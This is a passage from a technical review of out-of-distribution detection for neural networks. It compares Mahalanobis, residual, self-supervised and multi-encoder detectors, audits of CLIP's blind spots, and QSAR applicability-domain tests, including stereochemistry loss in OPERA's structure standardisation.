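The useful directions depend on the kind of novelty. For ViT-S/16, the 32 directions selected on ImageNet-OOD improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a detector on one set of unfamiliar images could therefore make it worse at detecting others.

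Training the network itself on novel examples has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with a third class, "unfamiliar", that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly labelled bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble the cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the porcupines.

They conclude from this that in-distribution data alone cannot identify the right directions. This seems correct for the ideal weighting, because no single weighting can be best for sets that need different ones. But simple changes made without any OOD data can still recover some of the loss. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians, which makes the features better match the assumption of a shared covariance matrix. This consistently improved detection across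 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. Some of the error in ordinary Mahalanobis detection may therefore come from Gaussians that fit the features poorly, which an engineer can correct in advance.

Li and colleagues' own results also support this. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily, so the Mahalanobis weighting was worse there than no weighting. On colon tissue, however, the Mahalanobis detector was the best of the five in the table, probably because the weighting amplified directions that the network had suppressed.

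### The oracle as an audit

The oracle is an example of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen features to test whether they contain some property. This makes it a cheap representation audit, and a high score is strong evidence. By the bound in the first section, an AUROC of 0.95 on features requires a total variation distance of at least

T ≥ 1 − √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

between the two groups, so the features must distinguish them to a large extent.

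A low score is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is one feature, in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and OOD inputs fall half at −2 and half at 2. Any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, because half the OOD inputs lie above all the in-distribution inputs and half lie below, but the distance from zero separates the two groups perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is a nonlinear rule of this kind, so it could in principle beat the oracle, and the "irreducible" error would then be larger than the detector's actual error.

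Li and colleagues' claim that no feature-based method can correct the errors they call irreducible holds only for linear rules on the layer they tested. Elsewhere they describe the oracle more carefully, as a proxy for the best possible performance. It was a reasonable proxy in practice, since its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was consistently higher than that of the best of six ordinary detectors. Training a small neural network on the same labelled features would show how much a nonlinear rule could improve detection.

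The same qualification applies to their result for large networks. Across the twelve they compared, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell only slowly with scale, and it still exceeded 5% with features from ViT-G/14. A nonlinear probe might remove part of that error. Pretraining can also expose a network to classes that are supposed to be new. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, softmax confidence detected ImageNet-OOD images much better when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection those images come from.

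The evidence of missing information is even weaker for the small CIFAR-10 network in the first section, whose Mahalanobis AUROC for dogs was 0.537. Li and colleagues base their claim that the dogs' features overlap with the cats' on a plot of the first two principal components, in which the dogs lie almost entirely on top of the cats. But ResNet-18 has 512 features, and two groups that overlap in two directions may still differ in the other 510.

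High probe scores can also be misleading, because a probe responds to any difference between two collections, including sharpness or file compression. Such differences would not help detect a new species photographed with the same camera. One check is to train the probe on some of the unfamiliar classes and test it on the others, ideally with all the images from one source.

### Looking in earlier layers

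The oracle used only the features just before the classification head. The network computes these features from its earlier layers, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about novelty than the full output of an earlier layer, and may contain less. Lee and colleagues improved detection by combining layers, as described in the first section, which suggests that the loss can be large.

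*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports a more recent test, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The main version combines 128 features from the second of the network's four stages with 512 from the last, and passes them to both the classifier and the detector. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. A small network, trained with house numbers and random noise as examples to reject, then combines this distance with two other scores. The table gives the AUROC for three versions. Centre loss is a penalty added during training that pulls images of the same class together.

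| Version | House numbers | New CIFAR-100 classes | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage only, with centre loss | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Both stages, with centre loss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Both stages, without centre loss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Adding the second stage raised the average by about 0.010. This is barely more than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.0085 for the main version, and each row of the table comes from a single run. The gain came entirely from house numbers and noise, the two kinds of image used to train the final scoring network, although the test images were different ones. The earlier features made no difference for new object classes.

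Other studies find that the benefit of intermediate layers depends on the type of novelty. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some intermediate layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 consistently beat an energy score on the logits. Early layers looked especially promising for covariate shift, where familiar objects appear under altered conditions. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested networks zero-shot, without training on the classes in question, and found that a single intermediate layer gave at best small and inconsistent gains over the last layer.

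These results are compatible with the inequality because it concerns the best possible rule. Early layers represent edges and simple textures. They may contain everything needed to recognise a new animal, but in a form that no simple distance or linear classifier can use. Ray's version also averages each feature over the whole image, which discards the arrangement of the edges.

An audit should still cover more than one layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained probes to classify images correctly after a change in conditions, and probes on earlier layers often did better than probes on the penultimate one. That task differs from detecting novelty, but the result shows that poor detection from the penultimate layer may reflect information lost in the last few layers, which a detector could avoid losing by using earlier features.

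### Directions that the classifier ignores

The last layer can also contain information that the head doesn't use. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and, on ImageNet, 1,000 logits. Because the head is linear, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the logits. Softmax confidence and the energy score use only the logits, so they miss an image that is unusual only in those directions, even though its features are clearly abnormal.

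ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, is a detector designed to use this sort of information. It finds the directions that contain most of the variation in the training features and measures how far a new image's features lie outside them:

r(x) = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(f(x) − u)‖

Here u is a fixed point in feature space that ViM computes from the head's weights and biases, the columns of P are the main directions, and I is the identity matrix. ViM multiplies this residual by a constant and adds the result to the logits as the logit of an extra class. The softmax probability of the extra class is the novelty score, so an image scores high if its residual is large and its ordinary logits are small. *WDiscOOD* (2023) also uses the residual directions, along with the directions that best separate the classes. On ImageNet, it had a higher average AUROC over six OOD sets than the methods it was compared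 with, for both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16.

On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that ViM improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets but made little difference or did worse for the transformers. It did better on Textures. In their view, such methods reduce the influence of irrelevant directions only by guesswork, because the training data do not show which residual directions matter.

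In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark, by contrast, scores based on residuals or on reconstructing the features were mostly the best at detecting OOD images with fine-tuned vision transformers. They trained on smaller datasets, CIFAR and TinyImageNet, so the two studies do not directly conflict, but Li and colleagues' result evidently does not apply to transformers in general. For convolutional networks, projecting the features onto the main directions, which deletes the residual, broadly improved the detectors. The residual therefore seems to be mostly signal in some networks and mostly noise in others.

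### Does neural collapse help or hurt?

How much the residual contains depends partly on neural collapse. In the limit described in *MahaVar* (2026), all training images of a class have the same features. The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean, with the largest possible angles between them, so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle. The head's weights line up with the class means, and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

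*MahaVar* builds a detector on this geometry, using the variance of an input's Mahalanobis distances to the classes. If the triangle has sides of length 1, an image at one corner has distances of 0, 1 and 1, so the variance is high. An image at the centre is 0.58 from every corner, so the variance is zero. Collapse makes such a detector more effective as long as unfamiliar images land between the corners.

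The most direct evidence that collapse helps detection comes from Harun, Gallardo and Kanan in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to give better detection, with a correlation of 0.77 over four OOD datasets, but worse transfer, with a correlation of −0.60. They measured transfer by training a probe on each layer's features to classify the OOD images into their own classes.

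In the transfer test, the more collapsed layers held less usable information about what the unfamiliar images showed. Detection could still improve because it only requires telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which is easier when the classes are compact. Collapse can therefore reduce the information in the features while making what remains easier for a simple rule to use. The comparison is weakened by the fact that later layers differ from earlier ones in more than their collapse.

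Harun and colleagues also tried to control the collapse directly. They added a small network, the projector, between the encoder and the head, and designed it to encourage collapse there. In the encoder they opposed collapse with an extra loss,

−(1/N) Σₙ log(distance from image n to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

which grows without limit as two images' features merge. The full network then detects novelty, while the encoder alone supplies features for learning new classes. In their experiments, the combination did well at both tasks.

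Ray reports the opposite effect on detection. Adding centre loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5 and improved accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but reduced the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Five runs with centre loss ranged from 0.921 to 0.945. The single run without it scored just above the best of these, which suggests a real but small effect.

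Ray offers two explanations. The first, that compact clusters reduce the space between classes, fits poorly with a ratio that tripled. The second, more plausible explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so when training pushes a variance towards zero, a small error in estimating it can dominate the score. The energy score that Harun and colleagues used does not have this problem. But the Mahalanobis distance worked well on colon tissue despite severe collapse, so the choice of detector cannot explain the whole disagreement.

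*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also argues that collapse causes detectors to miss inputs, in this case those with very simple structure. Its argument resembles the one about domain-sensitivity collapse in the previous section. It proposes scoring the main and residual directions separately, much as *WDiscOOD* does.

Researchers usually measure collapse on the training images, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite evidence that it often doesn't extend to test images. New in-distribution images may therefore fall outside the tight training clusters. A threshold set on training images would wrongly flag many of these images as OOD, while a threshold set on held-out images would have to be looser and would accept more OOD images.

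### Choosing a detector from the geometry

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked which detectors suit a given degree of collapse, rather than whether collapse is good or bad in general. They compared networks in pairs, measuring how much the two differed in eight measurements of collapse and in their detector rankings. If feature geometry affects which detectors work best, networks with similar collapse should have similar rankings. A Mantel test, which correlates two such sets of pairwise differences, gave correlations of 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method. The association remained after they controlled for accuracy.

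Detectors that compare an image with class means or decision boundaries did better in strongly collapsed networks, while methods based on gradients or on the overall shape of the training features did better in weakly collapsed ones. Performance also depended on how far the OOD images were from the training data. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best on close images, and detectors that use the geometry of the features became more competitive on distant ones.

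The shortlist predictor mentioned in the first section builds on these patterns. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained it on VGG-13 networks and applied it unchanged to ResNet-18 networks. For each network, they measured how far the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best detector available. On average, this shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than for the strongest single detector used everywhere. The comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best detector, which an engineer without OOD data might not choose.

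## Self-supervised encoders: detectors trained without the labels

Training a classifier does little to preserve information that its labels do not require. A self-supervised encoder learns without class labels, from a task built from the images themselves. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to give copies of the same photograph similar features and copies of different photographs different ones. Telling thousands of photographs apart takes more detail than sorting them into ten classes, so such an encoder might seem a safer basis for a detector. It also saves the cost of labelling. DINOv2, which filtered out unrelated images in the colon-tissue experiments, is self-supervised.

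But the substitute task also rewards the network for encoding only some information. If SimCLR makes its copies by flipping photographs and altering their colours, it trains the network to ignore which way an object faces and what colour it is. A detector built on those features may then miss an object that is new only in its colour or the way it faces.

### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, turn this into a theorem, using the same information-bottleneck loss as the theorem on domain feature collapse. It makes four assumptions:

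- The image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
- The answer to the training task, y₁, depends only on x₁.
- The class label, y₂, depends only on x₂.
- The encoder keeps everything needed for y₁ and, subject to that, minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁).

The features z then have no mutual information with x₂ or with the class. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. The features of new and familiar classes have the same distribution, so every detector that uses them has an AUROC of 0.5. Choosing different training classes doesn't help, because selecting by x₂ doesn't change the distribution of x₁.

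Suppose every picture shows a red, green, blue or yellow arrow, and the colour is the class. The training set contains only red, green and blue arrows. Each picture is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network is trained to predict the angle. An encoder that records only the arrow's direction uses 2 bits and has a loss of 2 − 2β. Recording the colour too would add log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to the loss without improving the prediction, so the best encoder discards it. If it also discards the colour of a yellow arrow, no detector that uses the encoder's output can distinguish that arrow from a red one.

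That "if" is a gap in the proof. No yellow arrow occurs in training, so an encoder that merges red, green and blue but maps yellow elsewhere has exactly the same loss. The theorem on domain feature collapse has the same gap. The problem does not arise when the encoder has trained on all four colours and only the detector's reference set lacks yellow, which is closer to the situation of a large pretrained encoder. The assumptions of independence and full compression are as doubtful here as for domain feature collapse. This paper also relies on Fano's inequality for partial dependence.

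A more general result, which the paper takes from earlier work, does not assume independence. Whenever an encoder loses information, some possible label depends on what it lost. No detector trained without labels can therefore work for every possible set of classes. A supervised encoder has the same limitation, but training on labels at least directs it towards the distinctions its users care about.

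### New classes from the same dataset

Ordinary benchmarks can hide label blindness. A detector trained on faces can flag photographs of lorries from any one of many differences, even if its features contain no information about facial expressions. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore propose a test called Adjacent OOD detection. They hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes, train the detector on the rest, and test whether it flags examples from the held-out classes.

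They used three datasets with similar-looking classes: about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. The supervised baseline was softmax confidence from a ResNet-50. The self-supervised networks had the same architecture and learned either by SimCLR or by predicting rotations, as in the arrow example. They also tested diffusion inpainting, which hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in with a generative model, and measures how far the result is from the original. The fourth method, CLIPN, is a variant of CLIP that also learns when a description does not fit an image. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three random choices of the left-out classes.

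| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, softmax confidence | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

On faces and cars, the methods that trained only on the unlabelled images did little better than guessing. The same SimCLR networks were almost perfect at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs, with nearest-neighbour AUROCs of 0.997 for faces, 0.981 for cars and 0.998 for food. An engineer who tested only with CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore miss the poor results on faces and cars.

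The supervised network did better, but still not well. It had also learned only the features that separate its training classes, and a new car model may not differ from the old ones in those features.

CLIPN beat the supervised baseline on cars and food without training on either dataset. Its advantage probably comes from its pretraining captions, which often name a dish or the make of a car and so work as labels. On facial expressions, the best of CLIPN's three scoring rules reached only 0.587. Captions containing "angry" often belong to pictures with no human face, such as one of an angry fist.

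The scores are consistent with label blindness, but they don't establish that the information is missing. Two photographs of the same car from different angles may differ more than photographs of two models from the same angle. A plain distance between features would then mostly reflect the angle, even if the features record the model, and without labels the detector has no basis for giving one difference more weight than the other. A classifier trained on labelled features, like the oracle in the ImageNet experiments, would show whether the information is missing or the distance fails to pick it up. The results also depend on how alike the classes are. On CIFAR-10, where a left-out class might be aeroplanes or dogs, SimCLR reached 0.776, compared with 0.853 for the supervised network, and both scores varied by several points between splits.

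How much this matters depends on whether new classes are likely to appear. A collection of disease images cannot include diseases that emerge after it is made, and these may look much like the known ones, whereas no new types of Second World War aircraft will appear. It also depends on the consequences of a miss. If a system only has to decide whether a patient is ill, treating a new disease as a familiar one does no harm.

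### Three encoders with different weaknesses

Large pretrained encoders are trained on so many kinds of image that nobody can derive their blind spots from a simple theorem. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) measured them for CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. For each encoder, Bhuyan fitted two diffusion models to the features of CIFAR-10 training images, one using the raw features and the other using features rescaled to equal variance. These models compute the log-likelihood of an image's features, and a low value marks the image as unusual. The table gives AUROCs for the better model for each encoder, for nearest neighbours on the same DINOv2 features, and for Bhuyan's combination of all six models.

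| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, diffusion | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2, diffusion | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| Combination | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

Among the diffusion detectors, each encoder is best at detecting a different kind of novelty. CLIP is best at detecting a change of domain, from objects to house numbers. DINOv2 is best at detecting new object classes but barely detects noise, blur and the other corruptions. ResNet-50 is best at detecting corruptions but weak on new object classes, which Bhuyan attributes to its sensitivity to texture and other low-level detail.

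The nearest-neighbour row shows that the diffusion model is partly responsible for the poor detection of corruption with DINOv2. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC of 0.867 on the same features requires a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.133) ≈ 0.48 between the feature distributions of clean and corrupted images. The features therefore retain a good deal of information about the corruption, but the diffusion model gives it too little weight.

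Nor is this insensitivity always a fault, because a classifier built on DINOv2 may well label a blurred photograph of a cat correctly.

### Predicting the weaknesses without unfamiliar images

Bhuyan proposes two measurements that require no OOD data. The first is the share of the variation in log-likelihood across ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the image's class explains. A high share suggests that the detector is sensitive to object classes. DINOv2 had the highest share, at 0.243 with rescaled features, compared with 0.109 for ResNet-50 and 0.096 for CLIP. The second is the drop in average log-likelihood after blurring the ordinary images and adding noise to them. With rescaled features, the drop was 4,171 for ResNet-50, 282 for CLIP and 81 for DINOv2.

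Across the six models, the class measurement had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the AUROC on CIFAR-100. The corruption measurement put the models in the right order for corrupted CIFAR-10. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the six models come from only three encoders, and three encoders would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The corrupted test set also includes several types of noise and blur, so the measurement closely resembled the test. Bhuyan warns that the measurement may not carry over to weather effects or sensor faults and advises engineers to use the corruptions they expect.

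Neither measurement explains CLIP's success with house numbers. Bhuyan suggests that a low class share predicts sensitivity to a change of domain, but the model with the lowest share, ResNet-50 on raw features, was the worst of the six on house numbers. The class measurement also requires class labels for the ordinary images, although the detector does not.

### Flagging what any one encoder finds unusual

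Since the kind of novelty is unknown in advance, the combined detector lets the encoder with the strongest alarm decide. It works in three steps:

1. Replace each model's log-likelihood with the share of held-out ordinary images that score lower. This is a p-value, and a small one means that the image is unusual.
2. For each encoder, take the smaller of its two p-values, and convert the result into a share of held-out images again. The second conversion is necessary because the smaller of two p-values is below 0.05 more than 5% of the time.
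3. Take the smallest of the three results and flag the image if it falls below a threshold that only 5% of held-out images fall below.

Statisticians call the last step Tippett's test. An image with p-values of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.01 is flagged because of the third, despite their unremarkable average. The rule suits encoders that specialise in different things, but it doesn't account for agreement between them. An image with three p-values of 0.06 would not be flagged, although three independent results that low are stronger evidence of novelty than any one of them. Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values, would flag it.

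Every added encoder also brings its own false alarms. If each of three independent encoders flagged 5% of ordinary images, together they would flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. To keep the total at 5%, each can flag only 1.7%, so an encoder may miss an anomaly it would have caught on its own. Bhuyan's proof that the combination detects at least as much as its best member is correct, but it compares them at the same p-value threshold, not at the same false alarm rate.

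The combination had an AUROC above 0.94 on all three kinds of novelty in the table, which no single detector in the study achieved, but the specialist for each kind did better on that kind. The paper's FPR@95 appears to be the share of ordinary images flagged, as in the colon-tissue experiments. It rose from 13.9% with CLIP to 30.9% with the combination for house numbers, from 16.3% with DINOv2 to 25.5% for CIFAR-100, and from 9.0% with ResNet-50 to 19.5% for corrupted images. But the combination greatly improved the worst cases. DINOv2 alone would have had to flag 95.7% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the corrupted ones.

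Removing one encoder at a time showed the same pattern. Without ResNet-50, the AUROC for corrupted images fell from 0.961 to 0.834, while the AUROCs for house numbers and CIFAR-100 rose by about 0.01 each. Including an encoder that doesn't help detect a given kind of novelty slightly lowers the AUROC for that kind.

A single diffusion model trained on all three encoders' features at once needed 647 million parameters, compared with 285 million for the six separate models. It did slightly better on corrupted images (0.973) but worse on house numbers (0.927) and CIFAR-100 (0.895).

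Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features did better than the combination on house numbers and CIFAR-100, and worse only on corrupted images. When CIFAR-100 was the training set, they scored higher on both difficult tests, with 0.930 against 0.892 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.881 against 0.806 for house numbers. A better rule on one encoder is therefore worth trying before using three, and the minimum rule might work better with nearest-neighbour distances in place of diffusion models.

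### Comparing two encoders to find near-collisions

Two encoders with different blind spots can help audit each other. An auditor computes both encoders' features for a large image collection and looks for pairs of images that are close together in the first encoder's features but far apart in the second's. A person then inspects these pairs to see what the first encoder missed. Swapping the encoders' roles is a way to look for what the second one missed. Researchers compare descriptors of atomic structures in much the same way.

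*Eyes Wide Shut?*, whose near-collisions appeared in the section on invertible networks, is an early example from 2024. Its pairs, called CLIP-blind pairs, came from ImageNet and a collection of web images. Researchers used them to build MMVP, a benchmark of 150 pairs and 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, answered both questions correctly for 38.7% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

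The differences fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting, text and viewpoint. On a second benchmark with 15 pairs per group, the original CLIP matched both images to the right descriptions for 19.3% of the pairs, and the best of the ten CLIP-type models tested reached 39.3%. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two groups, colour and the state of an object. No model exceeded 27% on orientation. CLIP learns from captions, which seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so given the theorem on label blindness, we would expect it to miss orientation.

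LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes CLIP's features as input, did badly on the same groups as CLIP, with a correlation of 0.87. The study presents this as a sign that the encoder's omissions limit the models built on it. But there were only nine groups, and some of the correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for any model.

### Missing from the summary or from the whole encoder?

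CLIP's image encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and a vector for each small patch. The search for CLIP-blind pairs compared only the summary vectors. Li, Koh and Du (2024) showed in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* that much of the detail missing from the summary vectors remains in the patch vectors.

Li, Koh and Du tested whether models could match two photographs to two captions that differ only in a spatial relation, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP matched both photographs correctly in 1.9% of left-right pairs. It matched 49% of individual photographs correctly, which implies that it chose the same caption for both photographs in nearly every pair. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP encoder with frozen weights, got 93.2% of the pairs right. A version of LLaVA retrained to read only the summary vector scored 8.7%, compared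 with 68.9% for a matching version that read the patches.

The loss the audit found was therefore in the summary vector, not in the encoder as a whole. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) similarly reports that CLIP can match images and text poorly even when its features contain the relevant information, because a similarity score cannot use some nonlinear patterns that a language model can. A detector that measures distances between summary vectors still has the blind spot, but its designer may be able to remove the blind spot by using the patch vectors, without adding a second encoder.

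This also explains part of the progress since 2023. On MMVP, as rescored by Li, Koh and Du, CLIP's own matching got 14.0% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%, and a later model built on Llama 3 got 50.0%, all with the same frozen encoder. GPT-4V's score doesn't indicate how well current models perform.

*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) retrained a CLIP model on edited images and long captions, raising its score on the second benchmark from 18.5% to 30.4%. SigLIP2, a newer encoder of the same general type, scored at most 36.3% on that benchmark before similar retraining, so using a newer encoder does not by itself remove the weakness. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), SigLIP2 encoders took the top six places and the original CLIP came 25th. With the same language model and image resolution, SigLIP2 averaged 53.1 over eleven benchmarks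 and CLIP averaged 49.8, but none of these benchmarks uses CLIP-blind pairs.

Another approach is to give the language model DINOv2's features as well as CLIP's. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, interleaving the two raised the original LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions. The gain for LLaVA-1.5 was smaller, from 24.7% to 28.0%. The test is biased toward this approach, because its image pairs were selected to be ones that DINOv2 separates. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) instead trained CLIP to imitate DINOv2's similarities between images. Substituting the new encoder raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 23.3% to 24.7%. Training the language model further raised it to 34.0%, but there was no comparison with a language model trained further on the old encoder, so the encoder's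 share of that gain is unknown.

### What two encoders cannot reveal

In an audit of a detector, one image of each pair should come from the detector's training set, and the first set of features should be the ones the detector uses. A pair that is close in those features but far apart in the second encoder's may contain an anomaly the detector missed. The pair still needs inspection, because the second encoder may be responding to something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Ranking the pairs by similarity within each encoder avoids the need for a fixed threshold, which can mislead because a cosine similarity of 0.6 may be low for one encoder and ordinary for another.

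The method cannot find a property that both encoders discard, because the two images are then close in both. Encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 commonly receive photographs reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. A hairline crack in an inspection photograph 4,000 pixels wide may disappear in the reduction, and comparing the encoders' features would then not reveal it. An engineer who already suspects the problem can draw a crack on an ordinary photograph and check whether the features change, as Bhuyan did with blur and noise. That test needs no second encoder, but it covers only the properties someone has thought to test.

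## Chemical applicability domains: stereoisomers with identical descriptors

Chemists often use fixed procedures to represent molecules, and the information these discard is easier to work out than what a large pretrained encoder discards, which nobody can list in full. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity or solubility in water, from its structure. Regulators use QSARs because tens of thousands of industrial chemicals need screening and most of them lack measurements.

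The inputs to a QSAR are descriptors, numbers that a fixed procedure computes from the structure. One-dimensional descriptors, such as molecular weight, need only the chemical formula. Two-dimensional descriptors use the molecular graph, which lists the atoms and the bonds between them. A fingerprint is a vector, usually of zeros and ones, in which each position records whether some fragment occurs in the molecule. In the popular ECFP fingerprint, the fragments are neighbourhoods, each made up of an atom and its neighbours up to a few bonds away.

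Stereoisomers are molecules with the same bonds but different arrangements of atoms in space. A molecular graph need not record this arrangement, and any descriptor computed from a graph that omits it has the same value for all of a molecule's stereoisomers. Finding these exact collisions doesn't require the kind of search that Jacobsen and colleagues needed for images.

### Why regulators require a domain

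In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for QSAR models used in regulation. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its accuracy and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. *Alert-QSAR. Implications for Electrophilic Theory of Chemical Carcinogenesis* explains that the domain must be defined because QSARs are reductionist models, reliable only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

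The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) defines the domain as the range of structures and response values in which a model predicts with a given reliability, but it prescribes no particular test. It also sets principles for judging individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable ones. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. However, *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covered, about 37%, had no explicit domain.

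### Ranges, leverage and neighbours

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual tests. The simplest accepts a molecule if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. This test ignores correlations between descriptors and empty regions inside the ranges.

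Leverage takes correlations into account. Let X be a matrix with one row per training molecule and one column per model parameter, and let x be the corresponding vector for a new molecule. Its leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The leverages of the n training molecules add up to the number of parameters, and the usual limit is three times their average. For p descriptors and an intercept, that is 3(p + 1)/n. Leverage is the Mahalanobis distance in another form. If M is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, with a covariance matrix that divides by n, then

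h = (1 + M)/n

Suppose a model has 20 training molecules and two descriptors, molecular weight and number of carbon atoms, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Ten small molecules cluster around (−0.95, −0.95) and ten large ones around (0.95, 0.95), so the descriptors have a correlation of about 0.9. Each descriptor ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, and the leverage limit is 3 × 3/20 = 0.45.

| New molecule | Inside both ranges | Leverage | Distance to nearest cluster centre |
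|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| (1, −1) | yes | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| (0, 0) | yes | 0.05 | 1.34 |

The molecule at (1, −1) is heavy but has few carbon atoms, perhaps because it contains several bromines. It passes the range test but fails the leverage test. The molecule at (0, 0) has the lowest possible leverage, even though it lies in the gap between the clusters, far from every training molecule.

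A nearest-neighbour test would reject both. One common limit, which *A multi-task FP-GNN framework enables accurate prediction of selective PARP inhibitors* applies to fingerprints, is

limit = d + Z × s

where d is the average distance from a training molecule to its nearest neighbours, s is the standard deviation of those distances, and Z is a constant that the modeller chooses. With d = 0.2, s = 0.1 and Z = 2, the limit is 0.4.

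For fingerprints, chemists more often use the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of fragments that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one molecule has 20 fragments, the other has 25, and they share 15, the similarity is 15/(20 + 25 − 15) = 0.5. Identical fingerprints have a similarity of 1.

All these tests work from the descriptors, so they give the same result for stereoisomers whose descriptors are identical. This applies to all eleven tests in the software library that Adamczyk and Staniszewski present in *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026).

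### How OPERA prepares a structure

OPERA is a free suite of QSAR models that began at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *OPERA models for predicting physicochemical properties and environmental fate endpoints* (Mansouri, Grulke and colleagues, 2018) describes the first 13 models and their predictions for about 750,000 chemicals. The EPA publishes these predictions online. The suite has since grown to more than twenty models. Brown, Sangion and colleagues (2025) compared its accuracy and domain tests with those of two other packages.

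Every structure first goes through a standardisation procedure called the QSAR-ready workflow. Mansouri, Moreira-Filho and colleagues (2024), in *Free and open-source QSAR-ready workflow for automated standardization of chemical structures*, list its steps. For an ordinary two-dimensional model, the main ones are:

1. Correct impossible valences, and reject inorganic compounds and mixtures.
2. Strip salts and solvents.
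3. Remove stereochemistry.
4. Convert equivalent ways of drawing a molecule to one form, and neutralise charges where possible.
5. Merge structures that now have the same InChI, a standard text code for molecules.

OPERA applies the workflow to both its training data and any structure a user submits. This consistency is sensible because two drawings of one molecule should not get different descriptors. It also means that spatial arrangement is missing from both the training data and the submitted structure when OPERA compares them.

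Next, OPERA computes 1,444 one- and two-dimensional descriptors. During development, the modellers discarded those that were nearly constant, had missing values or largely duplicated others, and a search algorithm then chose 2 to 16 of the rest for each model. The prediction is a weighted average over the few training molecules with the most similar descriptor values, or a weighted vote for the one yes-or-no model.

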